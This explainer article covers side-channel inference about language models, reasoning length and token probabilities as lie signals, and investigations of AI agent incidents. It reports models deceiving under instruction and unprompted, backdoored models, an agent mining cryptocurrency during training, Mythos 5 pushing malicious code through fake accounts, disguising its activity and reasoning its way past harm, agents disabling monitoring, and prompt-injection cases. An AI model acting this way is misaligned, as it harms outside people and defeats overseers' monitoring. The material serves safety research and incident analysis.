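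Software that processed each token separately identified 63.1 per cent of them, while software that used the choices for a whole 32-token passage identified 91.2 per cent, because neighbouring words help to resolve doubtful ones. Nuriyev and Kulp trained this software on 100 million tokens and tested it on new passages.

These figures assume that the eavesdropper has an accurate record of every expert choice in every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp did not obtain one from power or emissions. Ruyi Ding and colleagues had earlier used a GPU's performance counters to infer which experts were active. Physical signals might therefore reveal the choices too, but errors in the record would lower the accuracy. The experiment shows that a log of expert choices can be almost as sensitive as the conversation, which matters to companies that store such logs or split a model between machines with different owners.

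### What happens when many conversations are pooled

Packet sizes, processor emissions and expert records all preserve detail about single tokens, but much of that detail is lost when it is added up. In Pouryousef's experiment, software identified the category of the prompt 37.1 per cent of the time from the total amount of data in a reply, and 67.4 per cent of the time when it could also use packet sizes, timing and order.

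Adding up different people's conversations loses far more. Suppose one GPU is serving N people and an eavesdropper can measure only its total power. When one person turns to a certain topic, the total rises by an amount d. Each conversation's power also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of s. If these variations are independent, their variances add:

variance of the total = N × s²

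The standard deviation of the total is therefore s√N, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

d ÷ (s√N)

Suppose d is twice s. With one conversation, the ratio is 2. With 64, it is 2s ÷ (s × 8), or 0.25.

If the variations follow a bell curve, a reading taken while a lone user is on the topic will be higher than one taken while they are off it about 92 per cent of the time. With 64 users, this falls to 57 per cent, which is close to chance, and the Bayes factor for a typical on-topic reading falls from 7.4 to 1.03. The total includes too much unrelated activity, as it does for a large region around Broca's area. A more precise meter would not help, because the noise comes from the other 63 conversations.

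Averaging 64 independent readings of the same change would bring the ratio back to 2. Owen's group could repeat the measurement by asking a patient to imagine tennis again, but an eavesdropper usually cannot make a stranger repeat a conversation.

An eavesdropper may do worse on real chips than this calculation suggests. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, measured GPU power with up to 256 requests running at once. In tests that kept the number of running requests fixed, many started and finished together, so their power use did not vary independently but rose and fell together. If the variations of any two conversations had a correlation of 0.1, the ratio in the example would drop from 0.25 to about 0.09. Wang and colleagues also found that once a GPU reaches its power limit, extra work slows replies but does not raise the power. At that point d is close to zero, although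 the delay might still be measurable.

Pooling makes a change easier to detect when all the sources change together. If all 64 conversations turned to the topic at once, the total would rise by 64d, and the ratio would be 64 × 2s ÷ 8s, or 16. A meter on a whole building can therefore detect training when thousands of chips compute and pause in step, even though it could not pick out one user's question.

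Whisper Leak works even when a GPU processes dozens of conversations together, because the service sends each person's reply over a separate connection. Somebody watching one connection sees that person's traffic without anyone else's mixed in.

### From topic to purpose

The 100 questions in the Whisper Leak experiment include some about banks' duties regarding money laundering, the legal penalties and the defences available to an accused person. A bank's compliance officer, a law student, a defence lawyer or a money launderer could ask any of them. McDonald and Bar Or trained their software to treat all 100 as one topic, so it learned to ignore even the differences between the questions.

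The topic might still be slight evidence of the user's purpose. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 launders money, and launderers are 20 times as likely as other users to ask whether laundering is legal. Even if the software always identified the topic correctly, only about 1 in 500 of the users it flagged would be launderers.

One of Pouryousef's six categories, "adversarial" requests, is more closely tied to the sender's purpose, because these requests are usually attempts to make a model misbehave. The published figures imply that the software correctly identified about 71 per cent of them and wrongly labelled about 7 per cent of other requests as adversarial, a Bayes factor of about 10. But companies pay people to send such requests to find and fix weaknesses. The software may also be detecting the way models refuse, in which case it would flag an innocent request that a model refused by mistake.

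Even a complete transcript may not show what a user intends. A novelist checking a plot and a criminal checking the risks could both type "Is it illegal to hide where money came from?" and receive the same reply. An investigator would learn more about their purposes from their bank records than from the conversation.

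## Reasoning length as a sign of lying in language models

In experiments, people take slightly longer to answer when told to lie than when telling the truth. Language models offer a similar measurement, because many recent ones write out their reasoning before they answer. Some companies hide this text but still report its length. OpenAI's interface, for example, gives customers the exact number of reasoning tokens. If a model needs more reasoning to lie than to tell the truth, that number alone might reveal a lie.

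In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning length is a sign of lying in three models. They ran two small ones, Gemma and Qwen, on their own computers and used the larger GPT-OSS through an online service.

### Three roles and 210 questions

Each of the 210 questions had four possible answers. Some required the model to apply a rule, for example by deciding whether a student who falsely claims to have handed in an assignment has broken a rule against misleading people. Others were about what most people believe or what someone should do.

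Before each question, the researchers told the model to act as a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. They also told it to think step by step and then answer with a single letter, so the answers were equally short in every role. The model kept no memory of earlier questions. The final data covered 20 rounds of all the questions for Gemma, 19 for GPT-OSS and 11 for Qwen.

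Morales and colleagues expected lies to need more reasoning than truthful answers, because a liar has to find the truth and then hold it back. They expected the indifferent role to need the least, because it requires neither. The first prediction held in all three models, but the second failed in all three:

| Model | Reasoning tokens for truth, compared with lies | Reasoning tokens for truth, compared with indifference | Correct answers in the indifferent role |
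|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

The gap between truth and lies appeared for every type of question, except in Gemma's answers about what people generally believe, where the difference was only 1.6 per cent and could have been due to chance.

The models gave the right answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time as truth-tellers and a wrong one at least 96 per cent of the time as liars. The indifferent role worked badly. Random picks would be right 25 per cent of the time, but Gemma was right only 11.9 per cent of the time, which suggests that it used its knowledge of the right answer to avoid it, much as a liar would.

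GPT-OSS mostly told the truth in the indifferent role, yet its reasoning was about twice as long as in the truth-telling role. Falsehood alone is unlikely to explain this. If its correct answers had needed no extra reasoning, the other 24 per cent would have needed far more reasoning than truthful answers to produce that average. Something about the role probably lengthened the reasoning. The instructions also conflicted, asking the model to disregard the truth and to think carefully, and in at least one trial GPT-OSS wrote about the conflict.

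### Other reasons for longer reasoning

Some of the models' reasoning resembles that of a person holding back the truth. In one lie trial, GPT-OSS identified D as correct, ruled it out and picked A. But lying also required a choice that telling the truth didn't, because every question had three wrong answers and only one right one. In other trials, models compared the wrong answers to find the most thoroughly false or the most convincing one.

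Morales and colleagues say several other explanations are possible. A model may need more text to work out what an unusual role requires. Qwen, for instance, wrote about whether a bullshitter would answer correctly or "just say something". A model may also check its answer against the role before finishing, as Gemma did in one lie trial. Because developers train these models to be honest, a model may also generate more text before departing from that training. Qwen sometimes wrote that its role might be a test of whether it would break its safety guidelines.

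The researchers chose these examples without counting how often each kind of text appeared, so the examples can't show which explanation matters most. An experiment could separate them by changing one feature at a time:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among wrong answers | Offer two options instead of four, so only one is false | The gap between lies and truths shrinks |
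| Working out an odd role | Add an equally odd truthful role, such as someone who always denies what is false | The odd truthful role takes about as long as lying |
| Checking compliance | Tell the model to check its answer once in every role | The gap shrinks |
| Resisting honesty training | Use a version of the same model without that training | The gap shrinks |

The last change would be the hardest to arrange, because a model without honesty training may also be worse at following instructions. Another useful test would be to have the model encode the right answer, for example by giving the next letter of the alphabet. The model would still have to find the correct letter and print a different one, but it would mislead nobody. If encoding took as many tokens as lying, the extra tokens would come from replacing one answer with another and would not be specific to dishonesty.

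### Working backwards from Gemma's reasoning

The averages show how a model's reasoning changes when researchers tell it to lie. Someone monitoring a model needs the reverse inference, from the reasoning to the lie. Gemma's results allow a simple version of this calculation, because Gemma sometimes answered without any reasoning:

| | Truth-telling role | Lying role |
|---|---|---|
| Some reasoning | 3,006 | 3,955 |
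| No reasoning | 1,194 | 245 |
| Total | 4,200 | 4,200 |

Gemma produced reasoning in 94.2 per cent of lie trials and 71.6 per cent of truth trials, so the presence of reasoning favours lying by a Bayes factor of only about 1.3. Its absence is stronger evidence, favouring truth by a factor of about 4.9, because Gemma produced no reasoning in 28.4 per cent of truth trials and 5.8 per cent of lie trials.

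Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are lies. An answer with some reasoning would then have only about a 13 per cent chance of being a lie, compared with about 2 per cent for an answer with none. About a quarter of all answers would come without reasoning. A monitor could treat these as less suspicious, but would learn almost nothing about the rest.

Morales and colleagues report an odds ratio of 22.6 for this difference, which is easy to mistake for a Bayes factor. An odds ratio divides the odds of reasoning in one role by the odds in the other. The raw counts give odds of 3,955 to 245 and 3,006 to 1,194, a ratio of about 6.4. This is the product of the Bayes factors for seeing reasoning and for seeing none, so it overstates the evidence from either observation. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions.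 A monitor would rarely have a truthful answer to the same question for comparison.

The counts also group trials by role, not by Gemma's answer. Gemma answered correctly in about 155 of the lie trials. If all of these were among the 245 lie trials without reasoning, only 90 trials without reasoning would have produced false answers, and the absence of reasoning would favour truth by a factor of about 13. The Bayes factor for the presence of reasoning would hardly change.

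GPT-OSS and Qwen always produced some reasoning, so a monitor would have to rely on its length. How well this works depends on how much length varies between answers given in the same role. If lengths followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of two, a randomly chosen lie would have longer reasoning than a randomly chosen truth 54 per cent of the time for Gemma, 77 per cent for GPT-OSS and 88 per cent for Qwen. The real distributions fit this curve less closely. Qwen's, for example, had two peaks, with truthful answers clustered around the lower one, which would make its lies easier to pick out. Morales and colleagues did not test how often length would correctly identify a single lie.

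### Hard questions also take longer

Every question in the experiment appeared in all three roles, so differences in difficulty could not make the lies look longer. In ordinary use, questions vary in difficulty, which may affect reasoning length as much as lying does.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of a model's reasoning predicted how long people took on the same problems. This held both for questions within a task and across different kinds of task.

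In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the argument treats these correlations as causal. The objection is serious for the claim that models reason as people do, but it matters less for lie detection, because an honest answer to a hard question will look suspicious whatever makes the reasoning longer.

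Later studies found a less consistent link between how long people take on a question and how many reasoning tokens models use. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation even after removing the effect of question length, which strongly affected how long people took. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found that OpenAI's o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on items that took people longer, but found no general match across models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the token count a coarse measure of how much computation a model does.

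In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and Stechly (2025) trained models from scratch to solve mazes by imitating a standard search algorithm, so they could measure each maze's difficulty exactly by counting the operations it needed. The length of the models' reasoning matched this count only loosely, and mainly for mazes similar to those in training. They suggest that length depends more on how unfamiliar a problem is than on how hard it is. If larger models behave the same way, lying may take longer partly because training includes fewer examples of a model playing a liar. This would support the explanation that the lying models were working out an odd role.

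An honest mistake can also follow long reasoning. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions need longer reasoning, but that shorter attempts at the same question are preferable. A model that reasons at length before giving a false answer may therefore have been struggling to find the right one.

The way a task presents its options may also affect how much a model reasons. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when one option was already set as the default, perhaps because it needed more reasoning to evaluate the default. This difference is about as large as the gap between Qwen's lies and truths, and much larger than Gemma's.

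A made-up example shows how mixing easy and hard questions weakens the evidence. Suppose a monitor flags any answer with more than 500 reasoning tokens, and a fifth of the questions are hard:

| | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Hard questions | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| All questions | 59% | 24% | 2.5 |

The monitor could work better with a separate threshold for each kind of question, but setting these thresholds would first require knowing how long honest reasoning usually is for each kind.

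An outsider who can't see the token count could estimate it from the response time. The two were almost perfectly correlated for the models that Morales and colleagues ran on their own computers (0.97 for Gemma and above 0.99 for Qwen), and less so for GPT-OSS, which they accessed over the internet (0.78). But a slow reply may just be in a language that takes more tokens. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used this difference between languages to identify the language of a translation with more than 75 per cent precision.

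### Token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to each token it might generate next. If a model were less certain of its wording when giving a false answer, the tokens it chose might have lower probabilities on average, and a monitor could look for the drop.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested this with three models and several sets of questions. In one set of 100 ethical scenarios, they compared neutral instructions with instructions to give a plainly worded false answer:

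| Model | Change in average token probability | Average response length, neutral | Average response length, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +0.038 | 451 tokens | 522 tokens |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.047 | 485 tokens | 665 tokens |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | −0.016 | 1,673 tokens | 2,341 tokens |

GPT-OSS and GLM assigned lower probabilities to their wording when they gave false answers, but Qwen assigned higher ones. Asad and colleagues describe the direction of the change as "model-dependent rather than a common signature of deception". Someone who learned from GPT-OSS that low probabilities suggest a lie would draw the wrong conclusion about Qwen.

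Length was more consistent. All three models wrote more when the researchers asked for a false answer, which supports the finding of Morales and colleagues, although these lengths include the answer as well as the reasoning. Asking for a persuasive correct answer barely changed the length of Qwen's and GPT-OSS's responses and shortened GLM's. So extra instructions do not always lengthen a response, although persuasion is probably a more familiar task for a model than deliberate error. But on another set of questions, asking for a false answer hardly changed GLM's average length, which went from 2,075 tokens to 2,080.

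Asad and colleagues also examined deceptive responses that models gave without being asked for a false answer, using another AI model to label them. A deceptive response had a lower token probability than an honest one between 52 and 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Asking Qwen and GLM how likely their answers were to be true worked better, at 72 to 88 per cent. But this method relies on honest estimates, which a deceptive model might not give.

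### Deception without instructions

The models in the role-playing experiment gave false answers because the researchers asked for them, so the only aim we can clearly infer from their behaviour is following instructions. Most laboratory studies of human lying have the same weakness.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model playing a role might adopt the role's false belief, in which case its answer would not be a lie.

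They also compared instructed lies with lies from 13 models they had trained to keep something secret. One of these models reasoned that the user was female and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. One lie detector asked a model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each statement and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Its accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, fell from 85 per cent on instructed lies to 50 per cent on the trained models, which is no better than guessing. Activation probes, which look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity, also did worse on the trained models.

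Training does not fully explain the fall. The same detector performed close to chance when instructions alone made a model conceal the user's gender, so it may have learned to recognise only certain kinds of lie. A reasoning-length detector developed on multiple-choice questions could fail in the same way.

A model trained to deceive might also need no extra reasoning. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reasoning they found could come from acting against honesty training, and a model without that training might not need it. Training can also change what a model reports as true. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared, such as a woman's name. Two of the models rated their false answers about 84 and 87 per cent likely to be correct. If those ratings reflect what the models treat as true, the models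 were not concealing a different answer.

There is some evidence that models also reason at greater length before unprompted deception. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple games for points. In the main game, the model chose A or B and sent the other player a message, and then the other player chose. The model scored if the choices matched, and the other player scored if they differed. All 18 models sometimes misreported their choice without being told to. The four that produced reasoning wrote longer traces when they did this. Taylor and Bergen looked for this pattern only after collecting the data. Some games may also have both required more reasoning and given the models more incentive to mislead, which could explain part of the link.

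*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up, such as losing a pay rise by admitting that a colleague had done the work. Models recommended the honest option more often when they were made to reason first, and generally more often still when they reasoned for longer. Deceptive recommendations were also less stable, and rewording the question often made them honest. Yuan and colleagues contrast the effect of reasoning in models with studies in which people became less honest when they had time to deliberate, although in other experiments people cheated more when rushed.

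The two results can both be true, because Yuan and colleagues set the length of the reasoning, whereas Taylor and Bergen let the models determine it. A model might reason for longer when deception would be advantageous, and the extra reasoning might then lead it to answer honestly. Many long traces would then end in honest answers, which would make length a weaker sign of deception.

Yuan and colleagues gave a second model reasoning traces averaging nearly 1,000 words, cut off before they revealed the decision, and asked it to predict the recommendation. The second model was right about 97 per cent of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only about 53 per cent when it was deceptive. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons, even when the model that wrote them went on to recommend deception.

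Taylor and Bergen's games provide better evidence of purpose than reasoning length does, because they varied whether a false message could benefit the model. In one version, the other player chose before the model sent its message, so a false message could gain nothing. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice more often when the message could still influence the other player. An intention to mislead would produce this difference, but so could a learned habit of responding to competitive situations. Taylor and Bergen do not claim that the models have intentions, and compare the models' behaviour to that of birds that feign injury.

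## Explaining an AI agent's actions from its activity records

Taylor and Bergen designed their own games, so they could change the rules and see whether models still sent false messages. People investigating a real incident usually start with an alert and whatever records the machines kept. They have to detect that something went wrong, attribute it to a particular program or person, and explain why it happened, and evidence that is good enough to detect a problem may be useless for explaining it.

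### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, an AI agent that can run code and call other software. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME and was training it by reinforcement learning in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop an agent from affecting other systems.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a series of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. The firewall had detected unauthorised activity, but an intruder's program on the same servers could have produced much the same traffic as the AI agent ROME. A classifier based on the chips' power use might also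 have detected the mining, but would not have shown who started it.

The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training records, and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which ROME used tools and ran code. They also saw in the model's logs that ROME had started the steps that led to the traffic.

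The less often ROME ran code, the more strongly the matching times suggest that it caused the alerts. If it ran code 90 per cent of the time, ten alerts caused by an unrelated intruder would all coincide with its activity about 35 per cent of the time. If it ran code only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of all ten coinciding would be 1 in 10 billion. The paper's account of the incident doesn't give these figures. The logs are stronger evidence that ROME caused the traffic because they connect specific commands to it.

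None of these records shows why ROME issued the commands. Its task instructions did not call for mining or for the remote-access connection it also opened, and it needed neither to complete its tasks. The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, a phrase that combines two different explanations. If the mining was instrumental, ROME was using it as a means to some goal, such as obtaining more resources, but if it was a side effect, ROME may only have been trying out commands it had picked up in earlier training.

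ROME might also have followed instructions in a file or web page it read while working, and the wording of the task wouldn't rule this out. Investigators could look for such instructions in the text ROME received just before each violation. They could also check whether episodes with mining earned higher scores in training. If so, it would be more likely that training had reinforced the behaviour. The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent encounters a security hazard and avoids it, which may prevent further incidents but doesn't show what caused the first ones.

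### Matching a model's text to its actions

The Alibaba team had to combine its records after the event. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does something similar while an agent is running. It collects both the text passing between the agent and its language model and the operating system's record of the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

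Zheng and colleagues argue that neither the log of an agent's tool calls nor the operating system's log is enough alone to explain what the agent did. They imagine an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code but reads a web page with hidden instructions to add a security hole. The tool log would show that the agent ran a script successfully, and the system log would show a program writing to a file, both of which are routine. The tool log can also miss what happens after the agent runs a command that starts other programs. The system log covers those programs, but a reader can't use it to tell a harmless data-analysis script from a malicious one without the text that led the agent to run it.

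AgentSight runs small monitoring programs in the core of the operating system. It reads the model's text where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts it, so the agent's own code doesn't have to change. It then links text to actions in three ways:

- It traces each program back to the program that started it, and so to the agent.
- It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model.
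- It checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply reappear in the action.

Another language model then reads the combined record and judges whether anything looks suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues say that these links can "definitively establish" cause and effect, which is too strong a claim for links based on timing alone. Suppose a program that the agent started earlier opens an average of two files a second at random moments. It has about a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one file in the half-second after any reply, even if the reply is unrelated to the program. A match on an unusual file name is much better evidence, because it would rarely happen by coincidence.

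In one test, a coding agent followed hidden instructions to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In another test, AgentSight found an agent repeating the same failed web search. It also recorded 3,153 events from a team of six coding agents and showed that some agents were delayed waiting for access to the same files.

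These tests show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it flags harmless sessions, so we can't calculate a Bayes factor for an alarm. AgentSight added 0.4 to 4.9 per cent to the running time of three programming tasks, or 2.9 per cent on average. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three without.

Zheng and colleagues call the model's text its "intent", but it's safer to call it a stated plan. In the hidden-instruction test, the text showed where the plan came from, which is a large part of the explanation. The same kind of record might have shown whether ROME was following somebody else's instructions. But an agent may write nothing about its reasons, and some companies withhold their models' reasoning, so AgentSight would not capture it.

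### Attributing actions to an agent

AgentSight and the Alibaba team both had access to the machine running the agent. An investigator without that access may see only the account that carried out an action. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having separate identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared software keys, so several agents can appear under the same name in a log.

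An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how misleading accounts of an agent's actions can be. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could find protected data in a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and turned off some of the models' safeguards. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff reviewing the agent's activity soon found it had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

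AISI then searched the transcripts of all 122 test runs, using software and expert reviewers. It found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, the earliest on 25 July, three days before the alert. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The transcripts made it easy to tell which agent had taken each action. The public accounts would have been a poor guide, because one agent had created several and later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one.

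Detection also depends on which records investigators search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because it had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for another model to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

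### Testing whether the agent made a mistake

In the most serious AISI run, the transcript shows that when somebody publicly challenged the malicious code change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Changing its methods to overcome an obstacle is good evidence that its immediate aim was to get the code accepted, and it was probably doing this to complete the task AISI had set.

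It was less clear whether Mythos 5 believed the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise. It had called them "personas", and its task took place in a simulated network. In some runs, the instructions were also faulty and gave the agent reason to think there was no permitted solution. But this can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the information they needed.

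*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested the possibility of a mistake by replaying the run with different information. When an agent's transcript grows too long, software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers produced a summary of the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real.

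Mythos 5 resumed the task from each edited summary. Another AI system imitated the responses of websites and software, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers separately asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. With about four clarifications, it usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 replays. If the clarifications had stopped it half the time, the chance of this result would have been about 1 in 33 million. This is strong evidence that correcting the facts was not enough in this situation.

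Järviniemi and colleagues then kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which they found concerning. The explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack, whereas information about a real victim had not, so Mythos 5 seems to have responded more to the prohibition than to the harm an attack might cause.

These results don't completely rule out a mistaken belief. Despite the clarifications, Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned during the attack that the maintainer was simulated, so its answers to direct questions may not reflect the assumptions it used when acting. The wording of the question also matters. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Only three showed a clear mismatch when asked whether the maintainer was real.

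### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that would let it continue the task. They list 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also have these files, so the file is almost no evidence that the maintainer was simulated. Other arguments were circular. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

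All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers treat as a sign of bias. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact real. A model arguing that the maintainer was real had good arguments available, so it was less likely to use bad ones.

Two other findings are more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers questioned it after each step of the replays with all 16 clarifications, it became more likely as the task went on to say the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded completing tasks even when the reasoning was false, but they had too little information about the training to test this.

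Motivated reasoning also makes misconduct harder to detect. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour in one of its earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made that behaviour sound acceptable. A monitor like AgentSight's, which relies partly on a language model to read the text, could make the same mistake.

### Why other models held back

Investigators may also need to explain why an agent did not act. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons in the models' reasoning when they did not go through with it:

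| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |

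GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same record, but their reasons suggest that if an attack became easier, GPT-5.5 might go ahead while Opus 5.5 might still refuse. Making the attack easier would test this without relying on the models' own accounts.

Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to raise the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which is responsible. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a safe test that the newer models don't recognise. GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated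 that its tools' responses were fabricated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigated what the behaviour revealed about Mythos 5. The company considered the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). People can judge severity from the actions and their likely effects, even if the cause of the actions is uncertain. In October 2026, OpenAI also said it had no "satisfying explanation" for why some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

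The AISI replays are much better evidence about motive than the original alert, because they show how Mythos 5 behaved when the circumstances changed. But the researchers still had to rely on the models' written reasoning and answers to learn what the models took to be true. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the rest, the text doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it without writing it down. Activation probes might help to distinguish the two.

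## Reading internal patterns in brains and language models

To find out whether a model recognised a harm it never wrote about, researchers could examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Activations are far more detailed than a power reading or a count of reasoning tokens. Neuroscientists gain detail in a similar way when they look at how activity varies from voxel to voxel in a brain region instead of adding it up.

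### How pattern decoding works

Pattern decoding means training a classifier to read content from a detailed pattern of brain activity. Suppose a scan covers four voxels, which respond as follows when a person thinks about a beach or a forest:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forest | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average is the same for both thoughts, so it gives a Bayes factor of 1. A classifier instead gives each voxel's activity (x) a weight (w), as the lie-detection software of Lee's group did:

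score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

The classifier might learn the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0 from scans labelled "beach" or "forest". The beach pattern scores 2 and the forest pattern −2. A new, noisier scan with readings of 2.6, 1.5, 2.3 and 1.6 also averages 2, but it scores 1.1, so the classifier picks "beach". Researchers test the classifier on scans they kept out of its training, because with thousands of voxels it could fit the training labels by chance.

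This classifier can choose only between the two thoughts in its training data. If the person starts thinking about dinner and the voxel values are 2.5, 2, 3 and 3, the score is 0.5 and the classifier still outputs "beach".

In an early demonstration in 2001, James Haxby and colleagues scanned six people looking at eight kinds of picture, including faces, cats, houses and chairs. They then compared the patterns of brain activity in one half of the scans with those in the other half. A category's pattern in one half matched its own pattern in the other half better than it matched another category's in 96 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The method still worked after they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the category, so even weakly responding tissue carried information about what people saw. But the researchers had chosen the eight categories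 and knew which picture was on the screen.

### Decoding the gist of a story

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin decoded continuous language instead of choosing from a short list. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, and the team built a separate decoder for each person.

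The decoder described in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (Freeman, 2023) relies on forward inference, using a model of how the meaning of a phrase affects a person's brain response. A language model proposes possible wordings, and the decoder predicts the brain activity each would produce and keeps those that best match the scan. In terms of Bayes' rule, the language model supplies the prior and the scan supplies the evidence, so the output reads fluently even where the scan contributes little.

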